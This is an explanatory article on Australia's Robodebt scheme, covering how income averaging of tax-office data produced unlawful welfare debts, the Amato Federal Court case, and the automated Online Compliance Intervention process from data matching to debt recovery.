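# Automated debt raising in Australia's Robodebt scheme

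## Income support and income checks before Robodebt

Robodebt, officially the Income Compliance Program, was a scheme the Australian government ran between 2015 and November 2019 to raise debts against current and former income support recipients. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared the earnings people had declared to it with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office, and asked people to explain any difference. If someone did not reply, or could not show what they had earned and when, DHS generally spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in question (income averaging) and claimed back any benefit it then calculated as overpaid. The nickname came from the scheme's automation. Computers matched the records and sent the letters, and often no staff member looked at the file before a debt was raised.

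In *Debt by design*, the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford (2021) recounts how the government conceded a test case in November 2019, a week before trial, and the Federal Court then ruled the averaging unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, presented its report on 7 July 2023. The National Anti-Corruption Commission then investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026).

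By 2015 the government had been matching benefit records against tax data for more than two decades, and its staff had sometimes averaged incomes. This section describes how the department calculated and checked benefits before Robodebt changed the process.

### Who pays income support

Australia funds income support from general taxation, and the amount a person receives depends on their means, not on past contributions. In the Robodebt years, the main payment for unemployed people was Newstart. Students and younger jobseekers received Youth Allowance, and there were separate pensions for old age and disability. People often move on and off these payments. Whiteford cites a count of 4.4 million people who received Newstart at some point between 2001 and 2016, although only 400,000 to 800,000 were receiving it in June of any one year. A check on old records therefore reaches many people who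 left the system long ago.

The Department of Social Services (DSS) is responsible for social security policy and law. The Department of Human Services (DHS), since renamed Services Australia, ran the payments through Centrelink, where people claim benefits. Centrelink began in 1997 as an agency delivering services for other departments, an arrangement Whiteford likens to a split between purchaser and provider. DSS and DHS had separate ministers, and the Minister for Human Services was the more junior. The Australian Taxation Office supplied income figures but had no say in anyone's benefit. DHS decided what to do with the figures.

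DHS could devise a new way of checking incomes, but it needed DSS's view on whether policy and law allowed it. In October 2014, as officials from the two departments began discussing what became Robodebt, the department heads signed an agreement that promised shared responsibility for policy objectives and a shared approach to advising the government. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the departments cooperated less closely on this proposal than the agreement envisaged.

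### The fortnightly income test

People on Newstart or Youth Allowance who also had a job told Centrelink every fortnight what they had earned. They reported online or through an automated telephone line, and a computer then set their payment for that fortnight. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a July 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Commonwealth Ombudsman, points out that this was already an automated decision and had worked for many years. People supplied a recent figure and knew in advance that Centrelink would ask for it.

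The calculation has a simple shape. A person may earn up to a set amount in the fortnight and keep the full payment. Above that amount, each further dollar of earnings takes a fixed number of cents off the payment, until nothing remains:

payment = full rate − reduction rate × (earnings − free amount)

The payment never rises above the full rate or falls below zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that the full rate is $500 a fortnight and each dollar earned above a free amount of $100 reduces the payment by 50 cents. Someone who earns $300 loses $100 and receives $400. Someone who earns $1,100 or more receives nothing for that fortnight. The real test was more complicated because amounts differed between payments, some payments had more than one reduction rate, and some people could carry forward an unused part of their free amount.

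Even in the simple version, the payment depends on which fortnight the money is earned in. Suppose two people each earn $2,000 over four weeks. One earns $1,000 in each fortnight and receives $50 both times, or $100 in all. The other earns the whole $2,000 in the first fortnight and nothing in the second, and receives nothing and then $500. The second person is entitled to five times as much support on the same total earnings. When earnings are small, uneven income can instead reduce support. A person who earns $100 in each fortnight keeps the full payment throughout, while a person who earns $200 and then nothing loses $50. A four-week total, let alone a yearly one, is not enough to work out what any of these people should have received.

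The Social Security Act 1991 tied income to the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. As Whiteford explains, the earliest of those events determined the fortnight, and it was usually when the person earned the income. Wages for a shift on the last day of one fortnight counted in that fortnight, even if they arrived in the next.

In January 2015, DSS manager Andrew Whitecross explained why the department worked this way when he advised against the DHS proposal. He wrote, in an email that the National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces, that support should be available to people when they most need it. A person who earns well in March and nothing in April needs help in April, because the March wages may already be spent. The Royal Commission's overview, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), gives the same account of the policy.

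The rules were also meant to make it worth taking whatever work came up. In the late 1970s the income test was tighter, and policymakers worried about "unemployment traps", where a person who takes a job ends up barely better off. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford said that Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits into part-time and casual jobs. Under one such rule, people whose earnings reduce their payment to nil can stay registered with Centrelink for up to six fortnights in a row, and their payments restart without a new claim if the work runs out.

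In 2019, about 20% of people on unemployment payments and 35% of those on student payments worked part-time, according to figures that Whiteford collects. He thinks it highly likely that most of them were casual workers. In 2018, 51% of all casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. The fortnightly income test helped people with varying pay the most, but their yearly earnings were also the least reliable guide to what they earned in any particular fortnight.

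### Matching against tax records

Self-reporting is unreliable because people forget, guess, confuse gross with net pay, or lie. Since 1991 the government has checked what people declare against tax records. A Senate committee wrote in the *Introduction and background* to its June 2017 report on the scheme (Parliament of Australia) that the government had used tax office data to check employment income for approximately 20 years. The later version of the check, the Income Matching System, began as a pilot in 2001 and ran in full from 2004.

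The tax office's figures came from employers under the Pay-As-You-Go (PAYG) system. An employer typically reported one gross total per worker for each financial year, which in Australia runs from 1 July to 30 June, along with the period of employment. The period did not have to be exact, so an employer could enter the whole year for someone who had worked only ten weeks. PAYG data could therefore show that a person's declared earnings for the year differed from what the employer had paid, but not in which fortnight the difference arose or whether the person was on a benefit at the time.

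A discrepancy of this kind was a reason to look at the file, but it did not establish an overpayment. For example, a student who came off Youth Allowance while working full-time over the summer and returned to it in March might owe nothing despite a large gap between declared and reported income.

The Income Matching System produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of them, or roughly 7%. Internal DHS figures from late 2014 record 866,857 matches for the three financial years from 2010–11 to 2012–13 on which nobody had started a review. That is about 289,000 a year, close to the 300,000 figure. The Royal Commission and the Ombudsman's staff both use 20,000 for the number investigated, but a DHS manager gave a higher figure in a November 2014 email quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The manager wrote that the department had matched 260,000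 customers for 2013–14 and had the resources for approximately 30,000 reviews that year. The lower figure is safer for the usual yearly workload, because the manager was estimating capacity in a single year while the department was making the case for a new method. On either figure, about nine in ten discrepancies went unexamined.

From 2010–11 onwards, DHS could store the matched data, so unexamined discrepancies accumulated from year to year, and the department saw them as a backlog. In a brief drafted for ministers in January 2015, DHS complained that traditional reviews took a lot of staff time and often came up to three years after the person had stopped complying, by which time the debt was substantial. The criticism was fair, because a person who has been misreporting income in good faith is much better off hearing about it early.

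Staff picked the 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The Royal Commission, in the overview that Tasmanian Times reprinted, reasoned that these reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money for each year. If so, the hundreds of thousands of remaining files held far less overpaid money than one would expect from their number. The Commission inferred this from the way staff chose the files, so the conclusion depends on how well they ranked them, but any sensible ranking would tend to leave files with smaller overpayments.

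### What a compliance officer did

Once DHS had selected a file, a compliance officer read it for anything that might explain the gap, then contacted the person to try to reconcile the figures with them. If an overpayment still seemed possible, the officer used a formal notice under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 to request payslips or similar evidence. According to Meers and colleagues, DHS could suspend or cancel a current recipient's payment for ignoring the notice, while a former recipient faced up to 12 months in prison unless they were unable to comply or had a reasonable excuse.

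Often the payslips never came or did not settle the question. The officer then generally used the same Act's powers to demand information from the employer, asking in writing for payroll records that showed income for each fortnight. If the employer could not help, DHS looked for another third party who might. The officer entered the fortnightly amounts by hand into a debt calculation tool, which worked out what the person should have received each fortnight and compared it with what Centrelink had paid.

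The officer could also add a 10 per cent recovery fee to a debt, but only after deciding that the person had no reasonable excuse and had either withheld details of their income or left earnings undeclared, knowingly or recklessly. Someone who disagreed with the result could ask for an internal review and then apply to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could consider the whole decision afresh.

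Officers used averaging only as a last step, if at all. DHS guidelines let an officer apportion a yearly tax office figure over the debt period only after trying "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information". They acknowledged that the result could be too high or too low for people with fluctuating or intermittent work. Officers in the compliance branch understood the rule the same way. A June 2014 minute by Jason Ryman, one of the directors who developed the Robodebt proposal, described apportionment under existing policy as a last resort for cases where neither the customer nor a third party could supply the information. According to the Royal Commission, when officers did average, the recipient had often agreed that the figure reflected their actual earnings, as it would for someone on a steady wage.

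It is hard to know how often the old process overestimated people's income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission writes that there were "apparently few instances" of this and fewer complaints, if any. Some overestimates may have gone unnoticed, because a person who could not find their payslips would also have had trouble noticing that an averaged figure was too high. Still, few cases got as far as averaging. By then an officer had read the file and had normally approached both the person and the employer, and someone was responsible for deciding whether averaging was reasonable.

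### The versions of the scheme, 2015 to 2019

From 2015 DHS replaced this process in stages, under a series of names:

- **Early 2015 to June 2015:** pilots.
- **July 2015 to June 2016:** the PAYG Manual Compliance Intervention program, in which staff still handled the files but could rely on PAYG data if nobody replied.
- **July 2016 to February 2017:** the Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), the first online version.
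- **February 2017 to September 2018:** Employment Income Confirmation.
- **September 2018 to November 2019:** Check and Update Past Income.

Sources differ somewhat on these dates. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guidance page for the agency's staff, lists the same versions but gives dates only for the scheme as a whole, from early 2015 to late 2019. Some accounts date the OCI from September 2016, when it reached full scale, rather than from its limited release that July. The National Anti-Corruption Commission uses the name OCI for the entire scheme and so dates it from 2015. Whiteford places the introduction of Check and Update Past Income between mid-2018 and mid-2019. The end date depends on which event is counted. Press reports of 19 November 2019 described an internal memo that stopped DHS's successor from relying on averaging alone, but the government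 did not announce until 29 May 2020 that it was scrapping the scheme and refunding the debts.

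## How income averaging turned a yearly figure into a debt

All these versions of the scheme relied on income averaging, a short calculation that could produce a debt even when a person had declared their income correctly.

### The calculation

The most precise account comes from a test case that Deanna Amato, a former student, brought in the Federal Court in June 2019. In the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), her lawyers and the Commonwealth's agreed on how DHS had arrived at her debt. In outline:

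average fortnightly income = reported income ÷ days in the employer's period × 14

debt = sum, over the fortnights on benefit, of (benefit paid − benefit payable on the average)

In the second step, DHS applied the ordinary income test, except that it used the average in place of the earnings the person had declared for each fortnight.

Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, and claims no benefit. The job ends, and for the next 13 fortnights they earn nothing and receive the full rate of benefit. They declare their income correctly throughout. Their employer reports $13,000 to the tax office and enters the whole financial year as the period of employment, so the average is $500 a fortnight.

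An income test might have a free area of $104, then reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar of income between $104 and $254 and by 60 cents for each dollar above $254. An income of $500 would reduce the payment by $75 in the first band and $147.60 in the second, a total of $222.60.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
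| Benefit paid | None | Full rate |
| Benefit payable on the average | Not calculated | Full rate less $222.60 |

The supposed overpayment comes to $2,893.80 over 13 fortnights, and a 10 per cent recovery fee raises it to $3,183.18, although the person owes nothing. If the employer had entered the true dates, the same formula would have put all $13,000 in the months before the claim and produced no debt.

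DHS also used a cruder average to help decide who received a letter. Under the Employment Income Confirmation version, it multiplied the yearly total by the share of the year the person had spent on benefit, then compared the result with the income they had declared. In the example, it would have compared $6,500 with declared earnings of zero. A person who had reported all their income correctly could therefore show a large discrepancy simply because they had worked before claiming.

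### Deanna Amato's debt

Amato worked for a café during the 2011–12 financial year and began full-time study in February 2012. She then claimed Austudy, a payment for full-time students aged 25 or over, and DHS paid her $2,882.20 for the twelve weeks from 4 April to 26 June. She said in evidence to the Royal Commission, which Whiteford quotes in The Conversation, that she had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and stopped to study.

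The café had reported Amato's income as $24,811 for the whole year. In February 2018 a compliance officer divided that by 366 days, because 2012 was a leap year, and got $67.79 a day, or $949.05 a fortnight. On that income Amato would have been entitled to about $63 a fortnight, but DHS had paid her about $480. The officer raised a debt of $2,924.28 and added a penalty of $291.10.

The debt was larger than the sum DHS had paid Amato, because the officer had started the calculation on 21 March and her payments began only on 4 April. When she rang to query the debt a year later, another officer found this mistake and cut the debt to $2,504.42, plus a smaller fee, but did not change the averaged income figure.

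After she sued, DHS used its legal powers on 9 July 2019 to ask the café and her bank for records. The café replied within a week. Using the actual figures, DHS found that it had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $3.81 in another. It had also failed to pay her $482.83 for the fortnight from 21 March, when she was already eligible. It cancelled the averaged debt and waived the $1.48.

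One case cannot show how often averaging went this badly wrong, especially since a legal aid office looking for a test case would probably choose a clear one. But the error arose from ordinary circumstances. She had worked, then gone to university and claimed a student payment, and the Australian academic year begins in the middle of the tax year.

### When averaging worked, and why its errors hurt recipients

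The method gives the right answer when a person earns the same amount every fortnight and the employer's dates match the time they worked. If someone on benefit all year earns a steady $500 a fortnight but declares $300, the average and the debt are both correct. Under the rates assumed above, DHS has overpaid them by $120 a fortnight.

When earnings are uneven, the average is too high in some fortnights and too low in others. These errors tend not to cancel out, because people usually claim benefits when they are earning little. Averaging moves income from the months when a person was working and off benefit to the months when they were on benefit and had little or no work. It would favour the recipient only if they earned more while on benefit than while off it, which the income test makes uncommon.

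For someone who stays on benefit for the whole year, averaging can instead produce an underpayment. Suppose they earn $400 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, and declare both correctly. Under the same assumed rates, they lose $162.60 of benefit in the first fortnight and nothing in the second. Averaging treats them as earning $200 in each fortnight, so they should lose $48 each time. On the averaged figures, DHS has underpaid them by $114.60 in the first fortnight and overpaid them by $48 in the second, so it owes them $66.60.

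This holds for anyone who declares accurately, is on benefit throughout the employer's period and never earns enough to reduce the payment to nil. Each further dollar they earn reduces their benefit by at least as much as the one before (nothing, then 50 cents, then 60), so averaging their income cannot increase the total reduction. If DHS sets underpayments off against overpayments, averaging cannot produce a debt for them.

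The protection disappears once earnings reduce a payment to nil, because further income cannot reduce it any more. In the previous section's example, with a full rate of $500, a worker earned $2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, and correctly received nothing and then $500. Averaging assigns $1,000 to each fortnight, which gives an entitlement of $50 for each. That creates a false debt of $450 for the second fortnight, or $400 after subtracting the apparent $50 underpayment for the first.

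It therefore mattered a good deal whether DHS set underpayments in some fortnights off against overpayments in others. Read literally, the formula in the agreed facts would allow this, because it adds together the differences for all the fortnights. In Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), however, Amato's lawyers noted that the officer who corrected her debt in February 2019 removed the unpaid fortnight from the calculation but gave her no credit for it. The August review found a net underpayment of $485.16, yet DHS told her only that she owed $1.48. These were staff decisions on one file, and the general practice may have differed, but they suggest that recipients could not count on a set-off.

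### How many recipients had steady earnings

For the Royal Commission, Whiteford analysed DSS data on people who received Newstart, Youth Allowance, Austudy or either of two parenting payments between 2010–11 and 2018–19. Recipients of these payments made up about 91% of the people whose incomes DHS reviewed between 2016 and 2019. Whiteford reports in The Conversation that between 20% and 40% of people on Newstart or Youth Allowance had earnings while receiving the payment.

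Very few recipients with earnings had a stable income over a whole financial year. The share was below 3% for people on youth payments, around 5% for those on Newstart and Austudy, and between 5% and 10% for those on parenting payments. Among people whose income varied, more than 90% had periods when it differed from their average by more than $100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by more than $200.

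These percentages do not translate directly into a share of wrong debts. Some people's earnings varied but stayed within the free area, so they would have received the full payment under either calculation. The data also cover recipients in general, including many whom DHS never reviewed. Still, the method was reliable only when earnings were steady, and at least nine in ten people with earnings did not have steady earnings.

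Averaging did the most damage when people received benefits for only part of the year, as many did. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of the 2015–16 financial year, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point during the year. Whiteford thinks averaging's conflict with long-standing policy on part-time work should have been obvious from the start. Officials did not have his tables in 2015, but they knew that Centrelink collected earnings every fortnight because earnings could change.

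### Why an average could not prove a debt

Under section 1222A of the Social Security Act, a benefit payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" some provision of the Act expressly says so. DHS relied on section 1223, which covers payments to which the person was not entitled. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. To raise a debt, an officer therefore had to find, on some evidence, that the person had earned more in a particular fortnight than they had declared.

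Victoria Legal Aid argued that a yearly total was no such evidence. It related to the wrong period, and nothing on Amato's file suggested that she had earned the same amount each fortnight. If anything, the officer had reason to think her earnings had varied, because a full-time student is likely to work less during term than before enrolling. The total also consisted of what employers reported paying during the tax year, whereas the income test generally counted money when the person earned it, so wages for work in late June could appear in the following year's total.

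Other parts of the Act supported the same reading. Parliament had allowed income to be spread over longer periods in particular cases, such as certain lump sums and leave payments. In explaining one of these rules, which applied to pensioners, the government said it did not intend "to spread casual earnings over a period greater than a fortnight". Amato's lawyers argued that Parliament was unlikely to have written narrow exceptions if DHS already had a general power to average. In 2014, DSS's own lawyers had raised a similar concern about the fortnightly test.

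Under tax law, an assessment is generally conclusive unless the taxpayer challenges it and proves it wrong. Social security law has no equivalent rule for Centrelink debt notices. Courts had held since the early 1980s that officials must decide that a debt exists before they try to recover it, and Amato's lawyers argued that this had to be a rational decision. Sending a notice could not create the debt or require the recipient to disprove it.

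The Commonwealth replied in its pleadings that a notice could be valid even if the officer had miscalculated the amount. This reasonably protects an officer who misreads a payslip, but it does little for an officer who has no evidence of fortnightly earnings.

For years, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had been setting aside Robodebt debts because an average, by itself, could not show what a person had actually earned. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court judgment on a class action over the scheme, Murphy (2021) counted about 29 tribunal decisions rejecting averaging by 30 May 2017. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, then set out legal objections to averaging in an article. According to the Royal Commission, another tribunal member relied on that article to hold averaging unlawful, in a decision that reached the Department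 of Social Services in mid-2018. The Department of Human Services complied with such rulings in the individual cases but continued to use averaging in the others.

### The defence that people could correct the figure

DHS and DSS maintained that they used averaging only when people had not taken the chance to provide better information. An in-house lawyer at DSS advised in early 2017 that the head of DHS could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had been given a chance to supply information and had not done so. The lawyer cited no legislation or case for this. In 2018 officials told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the average was the best available evidence.

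This position has some merit. Recipients know when they worked, and the government cannot give up on an overpayment just because someone ignores its letters. If a person was on benefit throughout a job, an employer's total well above their declared earnings is a strong sign that they under-reported, although the total cannot show in which fortnights.

However, the defence depends on people having received the letters. Amato had moved in October 2014 and, no longer being on a payment, had no duty to tell Centrelink. DHS posted its first letter to her old address in September 2017. The second came back marked "return to sender", but DHS kept writing to the same address for almost a year. Officers rang her three times without reaching her and twice left a message asking her to call back. In September 2018 the Commonwealth took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. She learned of the debt from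 her accountant the following January.

In court the Commonwealth said its officers could infer from her silence that she "did not dispute" the tax office figure. Victoria Legal Aid answered that her failure to contact DHS showed only that she had not contacted it. Even if she had read every letter, an officer could not have worked out from her silence what she earned in April 2012. The law required officials to prove that a debt existed, but by treating no reply as proof, DHS shifted that burden to the people it wrote to.

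DHS asked people who did receive the letters about jobs up to five years in the past, although at the start of the scheme it had advised on its website that people needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful. Other recipients logged on, recognised the yearly total as correct and confirmed it. The Royal Commission found that DHS did not warn them that it would then spread the total across the employment dates the employer had reported and use it to raise a debt.

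DHS held better evidence than the average, in the income people had declared at the time for the fortnights in question. Under the Employment Income Confirmation instructions, officers could not use those declarations unless DHS had verified them or could verify them in conversation with the person, but they could use averaged tax data without any such check. DHS could also have asked employers for payroll records, as it used to do and as it did with the café that had employed Amato after she went to court.

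"Last resort" was also a poor description of how the scheme operated. In the 2015 pilots only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could expect most people not to respond. By 27 January 2017 DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those subject to the Online Compliance Intervention.

### The 10 per cent fee

The recovery fee had even less legal support than the debts. Section 1228B of the Act allowed the fee only for debts that arose because a person had withheld legally required income information, or had knowingly or recklessly misreported it. But officers following the Employment Income Confirmation instructions added the fee when a person had not provided information in response to the review.

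But social security law did not require people to answer those letters. The wording ("You need to tell us") implied that they had to, but DHS had not issued the letters as formal notices under its information-gathering powers. Ignoring a letter in 2017 also could not have caused an overpayment in 2012. Victoria Legal Aid pointed out that a wrong declaration at the time would have caused any overpayment to Amato.

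Instead of defending the ground its officers had used for the fee, the Commonwealth argued that, on the information they had, Amato had knowingly or recklessly misreported her earnings. The only basis for this was that her declarations differed from the average. That average could not establish an overpayment, yet DHS was using it to support a finding close to dishonesty, for which a court would normally expect stronger evidence. The Royal Commission found no sign that anyone designing the scheme had considered the legal grounds for the fee.

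### The Federal Court orders

Amato's case could easily have ended without a ruling. When another former recipient, Madeleine Masterton, brought an earlier challenge, DHS recalculated her debt to nil in the hope of ending the proceedings. By the end of August 2019 it had also cancelled Amato's debt and repaid everything it had collected from her. But it had held her tax refund for almost a year, and she claimed interest. Her lawyers argued that to decide whether she was owed interest, the court first had to decide whether the Commonwealth had been entitled to take the money.

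In September the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person earned a consistent fortnightly income over periods that precisely matched the employer's dates. This advice was close to what Amato's lawyers argued in November, and it led the Commonwealth to settle.

Justice Jennifer Davies made the orders on 27 November 2019, with both sides' agreement. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes her declaration that the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in the amount claimed. The government also conceded that it had unlawfully added the penalty and taken the tax refund. Mondaq's *Robodebt a government automated debt recovery system is unlawful Federal Court rules* quotes further orders that the demand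 for payment "was not validly made" and that the notice used to take the refund was "not a lawfully issued notice".

These orders concerned one person's debt. In June 2021, when Murphy approved the first settlement of the class action, he made a declaration covering the whole group of about 648,000 people, again with the Commonwealth's consent. It applies to payments that depended on fortnightly income. A debt decision was invalid if DHS had assumed that a person earned more in a fortnight than they declared, and had based that assumption solely on an average of tax data from a longer period. The declaration does not cover cases where DHS had evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount, or other evidence for the assumption.

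It therefore did not rule out averaging where there was good reason to think pay had been steady. It also did not establish that everyone with an invalid debt had received the right benefit. Some had under-reported their earnings and might have owed money on a proper calculation. Many other people in the class had debts that DHS had worked out from payslips or bank statements, and Murphy thought their claims were weak.

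Because the Commonwealth gave way in both cases, neither judge ruled on averaging after a contested trial. When Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a new settlement in June 2026, he set aside the 2021 orders approving the settlement that had produced the declaration, but left the declaration in force.

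## The automated process from data match to debt notice

The Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), the first online version of Robodebt, could take a file from tax record to debt notice without any staff member reading it. The Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), described the process in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. His staff had visited DHS, studied its internal documents and investigated individual complaints, including one from a woman he calls Ms H, whose case went through nearly every stage.

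Ms H worked for a business until November 2010, when she moved for personal reasons and claimed Newstart. She told Centrelink she had left the job. Centrelink contacted the business on 6 December and confirmed that she had stopped working there on 26 November. But the tax office's records showed her as employed there for the whole 2010–11 financial year, and almost six years later DHS used the tax office's dates to raise a debt against her.

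### Matching records and choosing files

Each year DHS compiled a file of everyone who had received income support, with their names, dates of birth and past addresses, and sent it to the tax office. The file omitted tax file numbers, which identify each taxpayer, because a 1990 law restricted their use in data matching. The tax office looked for the same people in its own records and sent back their income figures. DHS told Glenn that it sent about 80 million identities and got about six million matches. Eighty million is more than three times Australia's population, presumably because one person could appear under several names or addresses.

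Software then cleaned the data. It ignored trivial differences, such as a missing "Pty Ltd" after an employer's name, and ranked the remaining discrepancies by size and by how long the person had been on benefits. Before releasing an old file into OCI, DHS ran the match again in case the person had since amended a tax return. Matching the wrong person was rare, at around 20 cases a year.

DHS had matched and ranked files in much the same way before Robodebt, but compliance officers then took the 20,000 or so files with the highest risk and read each one before contacting anybody. In the scheme's manual version of 2015–16, DHS gave officers the next 100,000. From July 2016 it released all the rest into OCI, so the software handled the files least likely to contain a real overpayment, and nobody looked for an innocent explanation first. An officer who opened Ms H's file could have found the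 2010 check with her employer.

DHS kept some people out of the fully automated process. If a person's record carried a flag for a problem such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy, or showed that they lived in a remote area or needed an interpreter, DHS planned to write asking them to ring the compliance team. However, the flags were designed to show whether a jobseeker could meet the conditions of their payment, so someone who became ill after leaving the system would not have a flag.

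### The first letter

Under the old process, an officer who suspected an overpayment sent a formal notice asking for payslips. In the manual version of 2015–16, DHS replaced the notice with an ordinary letter that still gave a phone number and asked the person to call the compliance team. Under OCI, DHS wrote to people telling them to go online within 21 days and "confirm" their employment income. The software sent this letter to the person's account on myGov, the government's website for dealing with its agencies, or to the last postal address DHS had. People without a myGov account had to create one to see the details.

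The letter warned that DHS would otherwise update the person's record with the enclosed tax figures. It did not clearly explain that this could increase a debt, or mention that people could ask for more time.

It also had no phone number for the compliance team. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times, DHS staff deliberately left the number out to force people to respond online. They had drawn on "behavioural insights", research into how the wording and presentation of a message affect what people do. The expected savings depended on keeping people from contacting staff.

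Many people rang Centrelink's general lines instead, but after a long wait staff sent them back to the website. Some of their records carried the note "if customer contacts please refer them to their online account". A casual worker whom Glenn calls Mr R rang the complaints line on 3 January 2017. He said the officer could see the problem with his employers' names but told him to fix it online, and warned that at a Centrelink office he would have to use a computer without help. A week later he reached someone who took his figures by phone, and he turned out to owe nothing.

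DHS added the compliance number to the letters on 20 January 2017, two weeks after the Ombudsman's office had recommended it.

### The online portal

Compliance officers used to collect payroll records and type the fortnightly amounts into the debt calculator. Under OCI, recipients had to do this themselves. The portal showed the employer's name, the dates of employment and the total reported to the tax office. Recipients could correct these details or split the total into separate pay periods. They then had to declare that the information was true, under a warning about criminal penalties.

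If an entry fell within set tolerances, the software accepted it. Otherwise, it flagged an error for a compliance officer, who could fix the problem and return the file to OCI or assess the case by hand. A person who simply accepted the tax office's total did not trigger this review.

This affected Mr S, a casual security guard who said he had claimed Newstart only for periods when he had no work. The yearly total on the screen was correct, so he confirmed it on 22 October 2016. OCI spread it over his whole period of employment, and the next day he received a letter saying he owed $3,777.43. After he gave more detail about his earnings, DHS reduced the debt to zero. As Glenn pointed out, people on income support could not be expected to know how the income test worked, and the portal did not clearly mention averaging.

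People who suspected an error could still fail to correct it. Ms D had worked casually for three employers and had her payslips and a diary of her hours, but could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. The portal seemed to require her only to confirm her employers and yearly totals. When she requested a reassessment online, she got a text message at 2 am the next morning saying the original decision stood. According to the Royal Commission, DHS had not tested these screens with users before the launch. It had planned that testing for 2017.

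Many people no longer had the evidence. The tax office required people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years, but OCI covered earnings from up to six financial years earlier. Some staff insisted on payslips, although DHS had always accepted bank statements when nothing better was available. Ms H uploaded her bank statements and employment contract, then tried to get payslips from the business, which had changed hands several times. When she asked DHS to contact the business for her, an officer told her this was her responsibility and she should complain to the tax office about the wrong dates.

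### What happened when people did not reply

If a person had not gone online within 14 days, the software sent a reminder. In the old process, an officer would normally have written to the employer at this point. Instead, once the reminder's deadline had passed, OCI averaged the tax office figure over the dates the employer had given. Ms H had not responded to her first letter, dated 30 September 2016, and this calculation produced a debt of $5,874.53.

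OCI also averaged income for people who replied but left gaps in their earnings. Suppose an employer reported $10,000 and the person could find payslips for only $6,000. The software would spread the other $4,000 evenly over the fortnights they had left blank, whether or not they had worked in them. It did much the same when a person's own figures fell outside the tolerances and they could not prove them.

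Of the roughly 2,600 people in the 2015 pilots, 40 per cent made contact, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax office's figures. Only about one in five people therefore gave DHS their own figures. DHS had these results in August 2015, almost a year before it launched OCI.

People in the pilots lodged 45 appeals, a rate of about 2 per cent, which was lower than usual. When DHS wrote up the results, reviewers had decided only eight of these appeals, and they changed the debt in seven. A low appeal rate is weak evidence of accuracy when most people have not contacted DHS and may not know how it worked out the debt.

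People failed to reply for ordinary reasons. Ms B had been on Newstart for six weeks in 2010–11 before she found a full-time job. While she was overseas, DHS wrote to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. Ms G had opened a myGov account only to use Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the letters about her debt went there. She received the debt notice a few days before giving birth. Others saw the letters but thought their dealings with Centrelink were long over.

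Meers and colleagues describe OCI as optional. They say this made clear warnings more important, because DHS would apply the tax office's figures to the record of anyone who ignored the letters.

### The debt notice and the added fee

Once OCI had calculated a debt, it sent a notice stating the amount and telling the person to go online for details. The Royal Commission found that these notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the amount. Call-centre staff often could not say where the figures came from, whereas under the old process the compliance officer who had entered them could.

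Mr J's debt was only $92.28. He spent 47 minutes on one call. At the end, a staff member told him that there seemed to be an error and he could ignore the matter. Two days later he got a letter demanding payment. DHS eventually removed the debt after he gave his earnings over the phone. It refused him compensation, although it admitted that its officers' failure to explain the debt "indicates a knowledge gap".

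Compliance officers used to decide whether to add the 10 per cent recovery fee. OCI replaced this judgement with an on-screen question about whether any "personal factors" had affected the person's ability to declare their income correctly. If the person answered no, or did not answer, the software added the fee.

People saw this question before they knew they had a debt. Someone who believed they had declared everything correctly would naturally answer no, and OCI would then add a fee to their debt. Glenn gives other examples in which an officer reading the file might have decided against the fee, such as when a person had declared their income to Centrelink but staff had failed to record it. DHS did not explain the exception for a reasonable excuse in its initial letters until August 2016, and it left the explanation out of its reminders and debt notices.

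### Recovering the money

DHS then collected OCI debts in the same ways as other debts. Parliament of Australia's *Debt recovery*, a chapter of the Senate committee's June 2017 report, describes the main methods. If the person was still on a benefit, DHS could deduct money from each payment without going to court. A community legal centre in Tasmania told the committee that the standard deduction was 15 per cent of the benefit, although DHS said it could accept as little as $5 a week. DHS asked former recipients to agree to a payment plan. If they did not, it could pass the debt to one of two private collection agencies or take their tax refund, as it took Deanna Amato's.

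DHS told the committee that it used collection agencies only for former recipients who were "not engaging" with it. Ms G's case suggests that DHS did not count asking about a debt as engaging. She emailed DHS on 14 November 2016 to ask for an explanation, and an officer tried once to reach her. On 2 December DHS automatically referred her debt to a collection agency because she had not arranged to pay.

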